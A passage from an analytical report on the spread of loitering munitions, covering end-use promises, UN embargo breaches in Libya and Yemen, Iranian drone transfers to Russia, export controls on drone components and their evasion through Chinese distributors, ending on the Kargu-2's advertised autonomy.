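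Russia and the United States both had large aerospace industries, whose engineers already had much of the necessary tacit knowledge. The Houthis had Iranian help but no such industry, and could make only simpler drones. This suggests that general engineering experience matters a great deal, and that training from the original maker mostly speeds up those who already have it. The training probably saved Russia months, perhaps a year, on a drone it could have learned to build without Iran. That time was worth paying for during the war, but a government that had kept the Iranian trainers away would only have delayed the factory.

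## Promises about end use, embargoes and armed groups

Before selling weapons, governments usually ask the buyer to promise, for example, not to pass them on or not to use them for certain purposes. Embargoes and agreements among suppliers are supposed to back up these promises. With loitering munitions, this system has failed when a buyer passed a weapon on, when a government armed a client in breach of an embargo, and when a supplier had never accepted the rules.

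### The promises, and who checks them

The basic document is the end-user certificate, which an official of the buying government signs to state who will hold the weapon. The seller's government normally wants it before granting an export licence. It often includes a promise not to re-transfer the weapon (pass it to a third party) without the seller's consent. A seller can rarely take a foreign government to court for breaking that promise. It can refuse further weapons, parts and support, but, as with China's Harpys, this may achieve little once the weapons have arrived.

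Some sellers also send inspectors after delivery. The United States has one programme for commercial sales (Blue Lantern) and another for government sales (Golden Sentry), and Germany runs a smaller scheme. Loitering munitions are awkward to inspect because using one destroys it. An owner can explain missing munitions much more easily than a missing radar, by saying that its crews fired them in training.

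A UN Security Council arms embargo binds every state, but the UN has no customs service, so each state must enforce the embargo in its own ports and courts. A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the embargo, and a panel of independent experts investigates and names violators. The committee decides by consensus, so any one member can block sanctions on an ally.

Suppliers also coordinate among themselves. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share a munitions list that covers military drones and missiles of any size, including every loitering munition. Members agree to require a licence for these goods and to tell each other about some deliveries of major weapons, but each government decides for itself whether to sell. The MTCR has 35 members and is stricter about a narrower class of weapons. Russia and Turkey belong to both arrangements, while China, Iran, Israel and the United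 Arab Emirates belong to neither.

### Where loitering munitions fall under the MTCR

The MTCR puts missiles and drones in two categories. Category I covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Members judge these exports case by case, mainly on whether the buyer might use them to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

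| Weapon | Range | Weight of the whole weapon | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | About 500 km | 135 kg | II |
| Kargu | 10 km or less | About 7 kg | Neither |
| Shahed-136 | Over 1,000 km | 200 kg | II |

The Harpy and the Shahed each weigh far less in total than the 500 kg payload that defines Category I of the MTCR. The founding members chose that figure in 1987 because it was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. They were not trying to stop the spread of small conventional weapons, so it is a little unfair to count that spread as the MTCR's failure.

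The United States has loosened its reading of Category I three times since 2020. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Close allies had asked it not to. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, quoted in Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, described "great and widespread opposition" among them. The Biden administration kept the policy, and in January 2025 it allowed more case-by-case review for partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*.

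In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, an American official explained that the United States wanted to be the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to China Daily (2025).

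None of this changed the rules for Harpy, the Kargu or the Shahed, which were never subject to the presumption of denial. It could still affect them indirectly, because a government that reads its own commitments loosely is in a worse position to ask others for restraint. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* makes the opposite case, arguing that selling more American missiles and drones to chosen partners helps with today's threats and that the presumption of denial should give way. The history of loitering munitions could support either side. They spread widely without a presumption of denial, which is a reason to value it. But a country that couldn't buy a Reaper from the United States could often buy an armed drone from China or Turkey, so American restraint achieved less than it seemed to.

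### Harop and Warmate in Libya

Libya has been under a UN arms embargo since February 2011. In 2019 and 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA) in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. Turkey backed the GNA, while the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Russia backed Haftar.

On 6 April 2020 Haftar's forces published pictures of what they said was a wrecked Harop in north-western Libya. Shephard Media's *Loitering munition finds in Libya highlight export control gaps* treated the find as evidence that Turkey had supplied the weapon to the GNA. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) listed a Harpy, with the same date, among the weapons that reached GNA forces, but held no state responsible.

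The evidence against Turkey is circumstantial but fairly strong. Turkey had bought Harpys and, less certainly, Harops, and it is the only recorded buyer of either model that was helping the GNA. Haftar's forces had an obvious motive to embarrass Turkey, but they would have needed one of these munitions to fake the wreckage. Turkey had also reportedly already given the GNA two Israeli Orbiter-3 surveillance drones, which were shot down in July 2019, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israeli-made drones shot down in Libya*.

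If Turkey did pass on the weapon, it breached the embargo. Whether it also broke a promise to Israel depends on contract terms that neither government has published. Both reported sales predate Israel's 2007 export law. Shephard Media thought Israel might have to tighten its controls, but Israel announced no penalty against Turkey. Israel had few arms sales left to cut off, because the arms trade between the two countries had mostly ended after their diplomatic break in 2010–11.

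The Warmate found in Libya was even harder to trace. In mid-April 2020, GNA supporters posted pictures of a damaged, wingless fuselage from a weapon they said Haftar's side had been using near Abu Grain. Altair's *Warmate w Libii* (2020), in a Polish aviation magazine, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the weapon was a Warmate but did not disclose how it could have reached Libya. The company had exported Warmates to one NATO country and two Middle Eastern countries, and Altair considered the Emirates the most likely source.

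MILMAG's *Polish Warmate found in Libya* notes that Turkey, on the other side of the war, was also a confirmed user. Defence24's *Polish Loitering Munitions in Libya* concludes that nobody can say for certain who used the drone. Its undamaged wing mountings suggest that somebody broke it while preparing it for launch, or captured it in that state. The UN panel listed its supplier and user as unidentified, and Poland announced no action against any customer.

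The panel had more success tracing some Serbian mortar bombs found with Haftar's forces. The manufacturer, Krusik, confirmed that it had supplied them to the Emirates, so the panel could hold the Emirates responsible. WB Group presumably keeps sales records too, but a certificate only helps to catch a buyer if the maker or its government is willing to compare the wreckage with those records and publish the result. Poland had good commercial reasons not to do this, because it could embarrass a customer.

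### Governments that break the embargo themselves

Diversion accounts for a small part of the weapons that reached Libya. Most came directly from governments that wanted their side to win. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya attributed the Kargu-2 drones on the GNA's side to Turkey, which makes them, so no buyer had broken a promise. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2019) says that Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates supplied weapons "routinely and sometimes blatantly".

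The European Union's naval mission, Operation IRINI, could stop some smugglers but not ships under naval escort. On 10 June 2020 it tried three times to inspect the cargo ship Cirkin, which three Turkish frigates were escorting. The crew of one frigate replied that the Cirkin was carrying medical supplies and was under Turkish protection. The Cirkin unloaded in Misrata the next day behind a wall of containers. The panel called the medical explanation "totally unconvincing".

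The United States broke the same embargo for a different reason. GNA forces captured a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence system in May 2020, and the United States flew it out of Libya under a programme for studying foreign weapons. The panel found the United States in violation because the embargo also forbids exports from Libya. The case suggests that governments value captured weapons enough to break their own rules to study them.

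The experts who document these breaches can do little to make anyone help them. In 2019 the panel sent 417 letters to governments and companies and received 213 replies. Tunisia arrested one of its members that March and held him for almost two months.

The panel's verdicts have hardly changed since. In early 2021 the experts called the embargo "totally ineffective", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*. Later that year they counted fewer violations but repeated the phrase, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN*. The October 2020 ceasefire probably explains the drop in violations better than enforcement does. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024) judged more narrowly that the embargo was ineffective where governments controlled the supply chain. This fits the record better, because the same panels also describe seizures from private traders.

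The latest UN report on Libya covers October 2024 to February 2026. The experts found that states and individuals continuously breached the embargo, according to Lester (2026) in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*. They named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey, along with three people. Middle East Eye's *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms* adds that Haftar's forces trained in Belarus and that an air bridge from the Emirates was still running. A militia linked to Haftar was also helping to supply weapons from Libya to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war.

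Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) describes a case in the report that involves the mission itself. In July 2025, after an American tip-off, the mission took the container ship Aya 1 to a Greek port. The ship was carrying 240 pickup trucks, 86 of them armoured, which the panel classed as military equipment. The mission let the ship go, and a European spokesperson cited exemptions to the embargo, but the panel found that nobody had approved one. The ship unloaded 209 vehicles in Misrata and took the rest to Benghazi, against the mission's instructions. Il Foglio attributes the release to secret negotiations, in which Greece did not want to offend the Haftar family while migrants were crossing from Libya to Crete. The newspaper had investigated the case for months, and the experts confirmed much of its account, but the motive is its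 own reconstruction.

In April 2026 the Security Council renewed its sanctions on Libya with an exemption for technical help and training to reunify the country's security forces, according to UNSMIL, the UN mission there. allAfrica's *Libya* (2026) reports that drone strikes set a major Libyan oil refinery on fire that August.

### Iran's supplies and resolution 2231

Iran belongs to neither supplier arrangement, and it arms groups that other sellers avoid. In April 2015 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis. In January 2018 the UN panel on Yemen found that Iran had failed to prevent the supply to the Houthis of ballistic missiles and the Qasef-1, a one-way attack drone. Iran denied supplying weapons. Much of the trade moves in small boats, often as parts for local assembly, so inspectors can seldom find a complete drone. In July 2025 forces allied with Yemen's government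 seized about 750 tons of weapons and components that US Central Command described as Iranian. The seizure suggests that Iran could still send shipments of that size ten years into the embargo.

Iranian drones have also reached governments at war. The Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, writes that cargo flights brought reusable Iranian Mohajer-6 drones to Sudan's army. Six suspicious flights from Iran also landed in Ethiopia in September and October 2021, when its government was fighting rebels in Tigray.

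The Council had already limited Iran's arms trade in resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. One limit, which ended in October 2020, required states to prevent Iranian arms exports unless the Council decided otherwise. Another, which ended on 18 October 2023, required states to get the Council's approval before buying missile-related goods from Iran, as defined by a list taken from the MTCR. The list included drones with a range of 300 km. While this limit applied, Iran could not lawfully export such a drone without the Council's consent, although an MTCR member could sell the same Category II weapon at its own discretion.

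Western governments argued that Russia's purchase of Shaheds in 2022 was therefore illegal. Iran and Russia replied that the limit applied only to goods that could contribute to delivering nuclear weapons. Iran first denied sending drones to Russia, then admitted in November 2022 that it had sent a small number before the invasion. The UN Security Council never settled the dispute, and Russia, as a permanent member, could have vetoed any decision against it.

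The limit did not stop the largest known transfer. Russia was firing Shaheds and had signed the Alabuga contract about a year before the limit expired. By the time it expired, the Alabuga factory was making its own airframes, so the expiry could make little difference to Russia. The European Union and Britain kept their own sanctions on Iran's missile and drone programmes after the limit ended.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in resolution 2231 to restore older UN sanctions on Iran, which took effect again on 28 September. These are broader than the limits that had expired. Resolution 1747, from 2007, bars Iran from exporting any arms and other states from buying them. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force.

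The restored sanctions on Iran have had no clear effect on transfers so far. Russia reportedly shipped drones to Iran in March 2026, which would have breached the sanctions. A fall in Iranian exports after that would be weak evidence that the sanctions worked, because Iran was at war from late February and needed its own drones. The sanctions may have deterred customers who care about Western goodwill, but Russia and the Houthis had little of it to lose.

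### Refusals, delays and higher costs

The best-documented refusal of a loitering munition export involves Azerbaijan, to which Israel otherwise sold freely. A 2017 complaint to Israel's Defence Ministry about a sales team from the company Aeronautics alleged that Azerbaijani officers had asked the team to demonstrate the Orbiter 1K, a small loitering munition, on an Armenian military position. Tert.am's *Israel's Defense Ministry suspends licenses for dronemaker accused of bombing Armenia* (2019) reports that the two operators refused despite threats, and that under Israeli law the demonstration would have required a permit that officials seldom grant.

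Fox Business' *Israeli drone maker says some exports frozen pending probe* reports that the ministry then suspended exports of the drone to a "significant client", which Israeli media identified as Azerbaijan. The company denied ever holding a demonstration on live targets. Judging by Defense Mirror's *Israeli Aeronautics Allowed to Export Suicide Drones to Azerbaijan*, the suspension hurt the company more than the customer. The ministry later lifted the suspension, but barred the chief executive and two colleagues from the export register until a hearing. An Azerbaijani company had already begun making the drone under licence in January 2017. Armenpress reports a later $13 million contract that included maintenance of the Orbiter 1Ks Azerbaijan had bought. The suspension delayed a sale worth about $20 million and showed that Israel would enforce its rules on its own exporters.

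A blocked sale in Jordan did more damage to the buyers' plans. In June 2019 private military contractors were preparing an operation for Haftar, reportedly worth $80 million. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that they planned to buy surplus attack helicopters from the Jordanian government, which suspended the auction when it learned of the plan. The contractors bought six unarmed helicopters instead. Haftar was furious and threatened the managers, and 20 of the men fled to Malta by sea. The contractors were vulnerable because they depended on a sale that a government could stop, and they had only days to find a substitute.

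An embargo may raise costs even for governments that ignore it. Kazakhstan suspended the operating certificates of three airlines that were flying cargo for Haftar's side, and the panel found that the Emirates then had to use their own military transports. This was more expensive and made their involvement harder to deny. Russia also paid Iran a high price for drones, partly because few other governments would sell it such weapons. Some traders adapted quickly, though. One cargo aircraft went through three operators and three national registries in 18 months.

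Investigators' evidence has also led to penalties. In September 2020 the European Union sanctioned one of the Kazakh airlines and the companies behind two ships, the Cirkin and the Bana, all of which appear in the panel's account. Italy had already seized the Bana and arrested its captain. In 2026 the panel recommended sanctions on the people and companies it had found in breach.

These successes are probably underreported. Panels look for violations, journalists photograph wreckage, and buyers whom officials quietly turn away have no reason to publicise it. But a refusal achieves little if someone else will sell. Egmont writes that the Rapid Support Forces, whose main backer is the Emirates, received Chinese-made "kamikaze" drones, and that Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its military sales in Africa. Turkey belongs to both the MTCR and Wassenaar, which suggests that membership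 alone would not change what outsiders sell.

Buyers can keep their promises and still weaken a seller's control by ending their reliance on that seller. In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Switzerland refused, citing its neutrality, and Germany did not send it. The German company Rheinmetall then set up a production line in Germany for the same kind of ammunition, which did not require Swiss consent.

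## Controls on parts

Iran and Russia, like Rheinmetall, escaped some foreign controls by producing attack drones at home, since an embargo on finished weapons doesn't stop domestic production. But their factories still import most of the electronics, so governments that want to limit drone production now concentrate on parts.

Most of these parts are dual-use. The voltage converter in a drone may be the same model that its maker sells for cars or farm machinery. Older control regimes did little to control such goods. The MTCR covers some components, but a preliminary analysis in Hayes's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) suggests that very few of those in the Shahed-136 meet its thresholds. Even a complete drone can fall outside the rules. The test in EU law is whether an aircraft is "specially designed or modified for military use", and many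 drones do not fit that description until somebody adds explosives, often just before launch.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition including the United States, Britain and Japan set out to cut Russia off from ordinary electronics as well as weapons. The coalition now has 39 members.

### Three ways to control a part

A list-based control describes goods by their technical properties, and an exporter needs a licence for anything that matches. The rule is easy to apply because the exporter has to know only its own product, but it doesn't cover goods that the drafters left off the list.

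Controls on parts can also fail when buyers are not told that a part is listed. Britain has a special list of aircraft and drone parts that applies only to Iran. Many British companies that never trade with Iran do not record which of their products are on it, because doing so costs money and gives them no protection. Their customers abroad then have no way to see that a part is controlled, and can plausibly claim ignorance after sending it on.

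A catch-all control instead requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a military end use. American law lets exporters send simple consumer-grade electronics almost anywhere without a licence, unless the country is under embargo or the buyer or intended use is prohibited. The EU's version is narrower. Its main military test applies when the buyer's country is under an arms embargo, and Hayes points out that the legal definition leaves out the EU's own embargo on China, which dates from before the EU existed. The rule therefore does little to stop parts that go to a Chinese company first.

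The Common High Priority List is a third kind of tool, which the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up from what investigators found in Russian weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 tariff codes, the numbers customs officers use to classify goods, in four tiers. The first tier holds the microchips that Russia can least easily replace, and the last includes machine tools. The list creates no licence requirement, because other lists already cover its goods. It is meant to help companies and customs officers identify ordinary-looking shipments that need a closer check.

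Governments have put more pressure on exporters to check whether their goods might be re-exported. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), an official guide to the EU's rules, describes a legal duty on European companies that handle the listed goods to check for this risk. British officials ask exporters to prove they made these checks and mention possible prosecution if they can't.

The list seems well aimed. It covers more than 90 percent of the parts in a sample of Shaheds, Russian Kh-69 cruise missiles and North Korean ballistic missiles. High coverage is partly to be expected, because the list was compiled from the same kind of wreckage, but it does mean that officials know which goods matter.

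### What investigators find in the wreckage

The sample comes from Conflict Armament Research, whose staff photograph weapons where they land, record the markings on the parts and ask the manufacturers who bought them. Between February 2022 and April 2025, the group documented well over 12,000 components in Ukraine.

| Weapons examined | Parts in sample | Made in Russia or Iran | Foreign | Origin unknown |
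|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missiles | 3,211, together with the next row | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Russian drones of all types | (see above) | 7% | 68% | 25% |
| 20 Shahed-pattern drones, 2022–24 | Nearly 2,000 | About 1% | About 70% | About 30% |

Investigators identified the companies behind more than 1,400 parts in the Shahed sample, which includes both Iranian-made and Russian-made drones. All but 15 of those parts were foreign, from companies in 13 countries. American company marks appeared on 48 percent of the parts in Iranian drones and North Korean missiles, and on a third of the parts in Russian missiles and drones.

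These figures come from only the portion of the wreckage that investigators see, in whatever state it survives, so the sample is not random. The Shahed figure leaves out parts whose maker nobody could identify, and those could be disproportionately Russian or Iranian. A single weapon can also be unrepresentative. Conflict Armament Research reported in February 2024 that 75 percent of the parts in one North Korean missile had links to American companies, well above the 48 percent in the larger sample.

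A company's mark on a part is a poor guide to where the part came from. Chip companies often have their designs made in other countries, and some marked parts are counterfeit. Counting parts also doesn't measure dependence very well, because it gives a resistor the same weight as an engine.

The dates on parts show how quickly the supply network works. A Shahed-136 that investigators examined on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter made between 9 and 15 January that year. In about fourteen weeks, the converter had left its factory, reached Iran, been built into a drone and arrived in Ukraine. Its maker was in China and had no obligation to follow Western rules, so the converter is not proof that sanctions leak, though it is sometimes treated as such.

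*Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) gives better evidence that Western controls leak. According to a Ukrainian intelligence report, a jet-powered Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 held nearly 100 non-Russian parts, most of them attributed to American companies. Twelve had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so none of the twelve came from a stockpile built up before the invasion. The American chipmaker Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, but it could not explain how its diode, made in mid-February 2026, got into the drone.

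### From an Austrian factory to a Russian drone

In 2025 a Geran-2 from Kupol, a Russian plant in Izhevsk, landed in Ukraine without exploding. It contained a motion sensor that the Austrian company ams-OSRAM made in 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*, part of a project with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and other newsrooms, traces the sensor's route.

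The manufacturer delivered the sensor to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024. It then went to a company in mainland China, which ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user. The contract prohibited military use. The Chinese company may have resold the sensor to Russia, but leaked customs records show no Russian imports of the brand after early 2024. The reporters think it more likely that someone in China built the sensor into a small motor unit and sold the unit. A Bosch spark plug in the same drone, which Bosch made and sold in China, apparently reached Russia in a similar way, inside a Chinese engine.

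Usually, a manufacturer sells parts legally to a distributor, which sells them to a trading company in a country without sanctions, which supplies the weapons plant. Two parts from North Korean missiles had been exported legally by a European company to a distributor in Hong Kong, which listed three Chinese wholesalers as its customers. One of them had been attending trade fairs between China and North Korea since at least 2009. The European company would have had difficulty discovering this, but the distributor could have done so fairly easily.

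Conflict Armament Research finds that diversion typically happens at this middle stage. Manufacturers sell in bulk to a few partners they know, while distributors sell small quantities of cheap parts to many customers, some of them online. The parts have no individual serial numbers, and properly investigating each buyer would cost more than the profit on the sale. Hayes points out that distributors also lack manufacturers' information about suspicious order patterns. A contract clause binds only the companies that signed it. The EU requires exporters to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts, and the German chipmaker Infineon prints the prohibition on every delivery note, yet more than 20 Russian trading companies imported its products in 2024.

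Tracing may slightly exaggerate the distributors' share of the blame. It depends on answers from manufacturers, who can usually identify their direct customers but not later ones, so a distributor is often the last company on record. However, trade data also support the finding. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* summarises the OCCRP's data, which record at least 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, sent by 178 companies mostly registered in China and Hong Kong. The journalists found no evidence that any European manufacturer had broken the law.

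New companies to ship parts are easy to set up. Hong Kong does not require a company to have a physical office or a resident owner there. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Smart Sex Toy” Supplier Was Actually Shipping Microelectronics and Electric Motors* reports that the Ukrainian research group NAKO found 45 companies at a single Hong Kong office, many of them unsanctioned.

### Does denial make a country produce its own parts?

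Denying a country foreign parts might leave its factories short of them, or it might push the country to make its own. Which of these happens is also a central dispute over export controls on AI chips. The wreckage includes one case that looks like a switch to domestic parts and another that does not.

The first is a Kh-69, a Russian air-launched cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv on 28 August 2024. Of its parts dated 2021, 29 percent were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those dated 2023 and 94 percent of those dated 2024. If these figures are taken at face value, the controls led Russia to replace most foreign parts with its own within about two years.

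But the missile as a whole was still only about half Russian. Investigators analysed 466 of its parts, and 45 percent were Russian parts made in 2023. The percentages work out to about two dozen foreign parts from 2023 and roughly 200 from 2022 or earlier. The factory was still using up old foreign stock, and the new parts it added were nearly all Russian. Progress also varied by component, as Russian companies had made 30 of 39 transistors of one type but only 20 of 71 voltage converters.

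Delivery times could explain part of the pattern. Russian parts can reach a Russian factory within weeks, while foreign ones have to pass through intermediaries, so the newest parts in any Russian missile would tend to be domestic. This might well explain the figure for 2024, since Russia assembled the missile between April and June that year. It is a weaker explanation for 2023, because foreign parts were reaching drone factories within months. Russia had also been trying to replace imported military components since the sanctions of 2014, so the 2022 controls can't be the only cause. The evidence also comes from a single missile, and Conflict Armament Research has documented only three of that type.

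The Shahed sample and the Geran-4 of August 2026 show that Russia did not switch to Russian parts in its drones as it did in its missiles. It had less reason to, because export controls on the drone parts never really worked. The parts were ordinary commercial goods on sale in China, and a factory that makes thousands of drones a month needs cheap parts in quantity more than it needs Russian ones. Missiles are made in much smaller numbers, so their makers can afford to pay more for a secure supply.

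Russia seems to have changed which foreign suppliers it uses for the drones. *Ukraine war* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that American parts made up as much as 80 percent of some Shaheds in 2023 and that Chinese parts now make up as much as 60 percent. Both figures are maximums for particular drones, and they fit the Geran-4 poorly because its parts are mostly American. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, compared a drone from 2025 with one from 2026 and found that Chinese parts had replaced only some of the simpler Western ones. Russia appears to switch when a Chinese part is good enough and to keep buying Western chips otherwise.

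Counting parts can also give a false impression of self-sufficiency, because the result depends on whether one counts whole units or the chips inside them. A Geran-2 from the Alabuga plant had more Russian-made units than one from Kupol, but it also had more foreign parts, 294 against 112. One of its Russian-made units was full of American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese electronics. Kupol relied more on Chinese-made parts.

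### Chinese engines and electronics

*Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* (Frontelligence) identifies engines and electronics as the main bottlenecks in Russian drone production, and China as the supplier that removed them. One Shenzhen company exported $58.4 million of aviation goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024. Its shipments in 2023 and 2024 included about $22 million of engines and components, and one of its main customers has links to Kupol. Russian plants also imported a production line for drone bodies and about 3,000 tonnes of carbon-fibre material from China. *China says it didn't start the war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company sent a sanctioned Russian plant 46 tons of carbon fibre, allegedly enough for 1,300 attack drones.

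Some of this trade was undisguised. Customs papers for batteries going to a company in Alabuga described them as intended for the "special military operation", Russia's name for the war. A catch-all rule depends on what the exporter knows, and this exporter could hardly claim ignorance. But no Western government could enforce such a rule here, and the Chinese government did not stop the shipments. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that Chinese or Hong Kong authorities took part in or knew about the supply chains it traced.

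Since September 2024, China has restricted exports of aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts that are specially designed for certain drones. The Shahed's engine has more than twice that power. But China's notice identified the restricted engines partly by tariff code, and Frontelligence found that a Russian trader had imported engines of this type under a code not listed in the notice. The United States has tried to close a similar gap in its rules on Russia. In one amendment, BIS, the American export-control office, added 522 tariff codes so that exporters could not avoid the licence requirement by reclassifying their goods.

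China revised its drone export controls in October 2026, and the changes took effect on 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) lists autopilots and the larger turbojet engines among the items that now need a licence, in addition to the engines above 16 kilowatts. According to *Licensed, not banned* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine's sanctions commissioner believes the rules cover the Geran's engines and sees an opportunity for Ukraine. That may be optimistic, because a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that China would approve applications that meet its requirements (*China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026), and nobody outside the government knows how it will judge a Russian application.

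Chinese sellers did not seem worried just before the change. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes journalists who posed as a Russian military supplier and asked a manufacturer for 500 of its modems. The manufacturer sent them an invoice for $2.87 million and did not object to military use.

If China refused licences, the effect could be large. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia depends entirely on Chinese turbojets for its newer drones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*. Each drone uses up one engine, so a cut-off would reduce output as soon as stocks ran out. Israel's refusal to service China's Harpys took effect far more slowly, because those drones were in storage. Russia could respond by learning to build the engines or finding another seller,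 and the Kh-69 suggests its industry can replace some kinds of part within a couple of years.

### Evidence of cost and delay

The most famous claim cited as a sign that the controls were hurting Russia was probably wrong. In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that Russia was taking parts from dishwashers and refrigerators for its weapons, and other officials repeated it. Conflict Armament Research found no direct evidence for this. It found commercial components that are used in many kinds of product.

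The controls stopped some trade. KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation systems for missiles, had bought equipment from a European subsidiary. Those purchases ended immediately after February 2022, but its imports from a Chinese company rose at the same time, so any delay was short. Conflict Armament Research did not see a Russian weapon containing a part made after the invasion until March 2023. Russia may have needed a year to rebuild its supply, or it may have used its stock first.

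Evading the controls must take money and effort. Only about 12 percent of the carbon-fibre material came directly from the Chinese producers, and the intermediaries who handled the rest presumably took a margin. Russian buyers have also set up new companies and replaced managers on paper. Frontelligence describes a chief executive who was formally dismissed after sanctions but stayed on as a "project manager" and kept signing import contracts.

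None of these investigations measures the extra cost, but Russia seems able to bear it, since the Geran became much cheaper as output grew. Without controls, the price might have fallen further and output might have risen faster. But if the goal was to keep Russia from mass-producing drones, the controls failed.

Uneven enforcement probably explains some of the failure. The United States, the EU and Ukraine have often sanctioned different companies, so a supplier blocked by one can keep trading through the others' banks and shippers. In December 2023 the United States sanctioned a company that did not exist. American officials are still adding names, and The Insider's *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran’s defense industry* (2026) reports penalties in September on ten people and companies that procured weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry. Some of those goods went to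 the state company that makes Shaheds.

### Checking the end use of parts

Hayes doubts that longer lists would help, because small drones and their components are too common for licensing to be practical, and the governments that would have to agree on a list are at odds. He proposes a broader end-use control, which would require a licence for any goods, listed or not, if the exporter knew, had been told, or had reason to suspect that they would be used for a prohibited purpose. An exporter who ignored obvious warning signs would then be breaking the law. Britain's present rule covers only unlisted goods, and applies only if the exporter knows of the prohibited use or the government has told them of it.

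The control would start with drone parts and could later expand. Hayes thinks Britain could adopt it fairly easily, while the EU would have more trouble because of how its law defines arms embargoes. The United States already has a similar control, which requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that is going to certain drone programmes in 22 countries, but the Common High Priority List is aimed at only two of those countries.

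Hayes himself raises the most serious objection, that many of the parts come from countries that would not participate. British and European rules do not cover Chinese engines. Even for European parts, the new test would often apply to the wrong company. ams-OSRAM had a contract, a named end user and a ban on military use, and it is hard to see what should have made it suspicious in July 2024.

More checks may also be unfair, because exporters who are trying to comply would pay for them while the rest carried on as before. Hayes criticises British officials for already treating companies as if they had a duty to prevent diversion, although the law gives a defence to any exporter with no reasonable grounds for suspicion. But a low-value shipment is worth investigating only if the penalty for not doing so is high, so some pressure of this kind seems unavoidable if the checks are to happen.

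Distributors are a more promising target. Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 tracing requests, and many of the resulting investigations, covering hundreds of supply chains, led to the same handful of large distributors. A large distributor has regular suppliers, a reputation and many legitimate customers to lose, so it can't reopen under another name as easily as a shell company can. Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has asked manufacturers to send staff to Kyiv to read the markings on recovered parts and cut off the distributors responsible. He told The Kyiv Independent that cooperation between Ukraine's security service and the FBI had closed down "quite a number" of supplies, but gave no figures.

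The EU has also begun to act against whole countries. In April 2026 it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and certain radios to Kyrgyzstan, because trade data showed a surge of high-priority goods passing through the country to Russia. Kinstellar, a law firm, notes that this was the first use of a power the EU created in 2023, and that the same analysis of trade data could justify measures against other countries. Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026) calls for the ban to cover all the key high-priority goods. But the customs records the journalists examined show that only a small portion of the sanctioned Western components reached Russia through Kyrgyzstan, Turkey, the Emirates, Thailand or India. Most came from China, and Alex Prezanti, a sanctions lawyer who spoke to the OCCRP, expects the EU to leave China alone because using the same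 power there would amount to a trade war.

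## Kargu and the export of autonomous targeting

By May 2023, 32 countries had shown loitering munitions or similar drones of their own design, so the airframes had spread widely. It is much less clear whether autonomous targeting has spread with them. A chip recovered from a crashed drone often carries its maker's name and a date, but the software that a drone with a camera needs to pick a target by itself is much harder to trace.

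A weapon advertised as having an attack mode that needs no operator may not have that mode, or its owner may never switch it on. Journalists and campaigners often treat such advertisements as proof that an army has used the mode. The most famous example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter made by STM.

### What STM advertised

The Kargu-2 can fly for about half an hour, and Turkish forces have had it since 2018. According to Bode and Watts, STM called it an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" in an April 2018 promotional video. The video showed it detecting and striking a parked pick-up truck. STM also said that machine learning let the drone act against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", according to a 2021 Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of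 the Red Cross.

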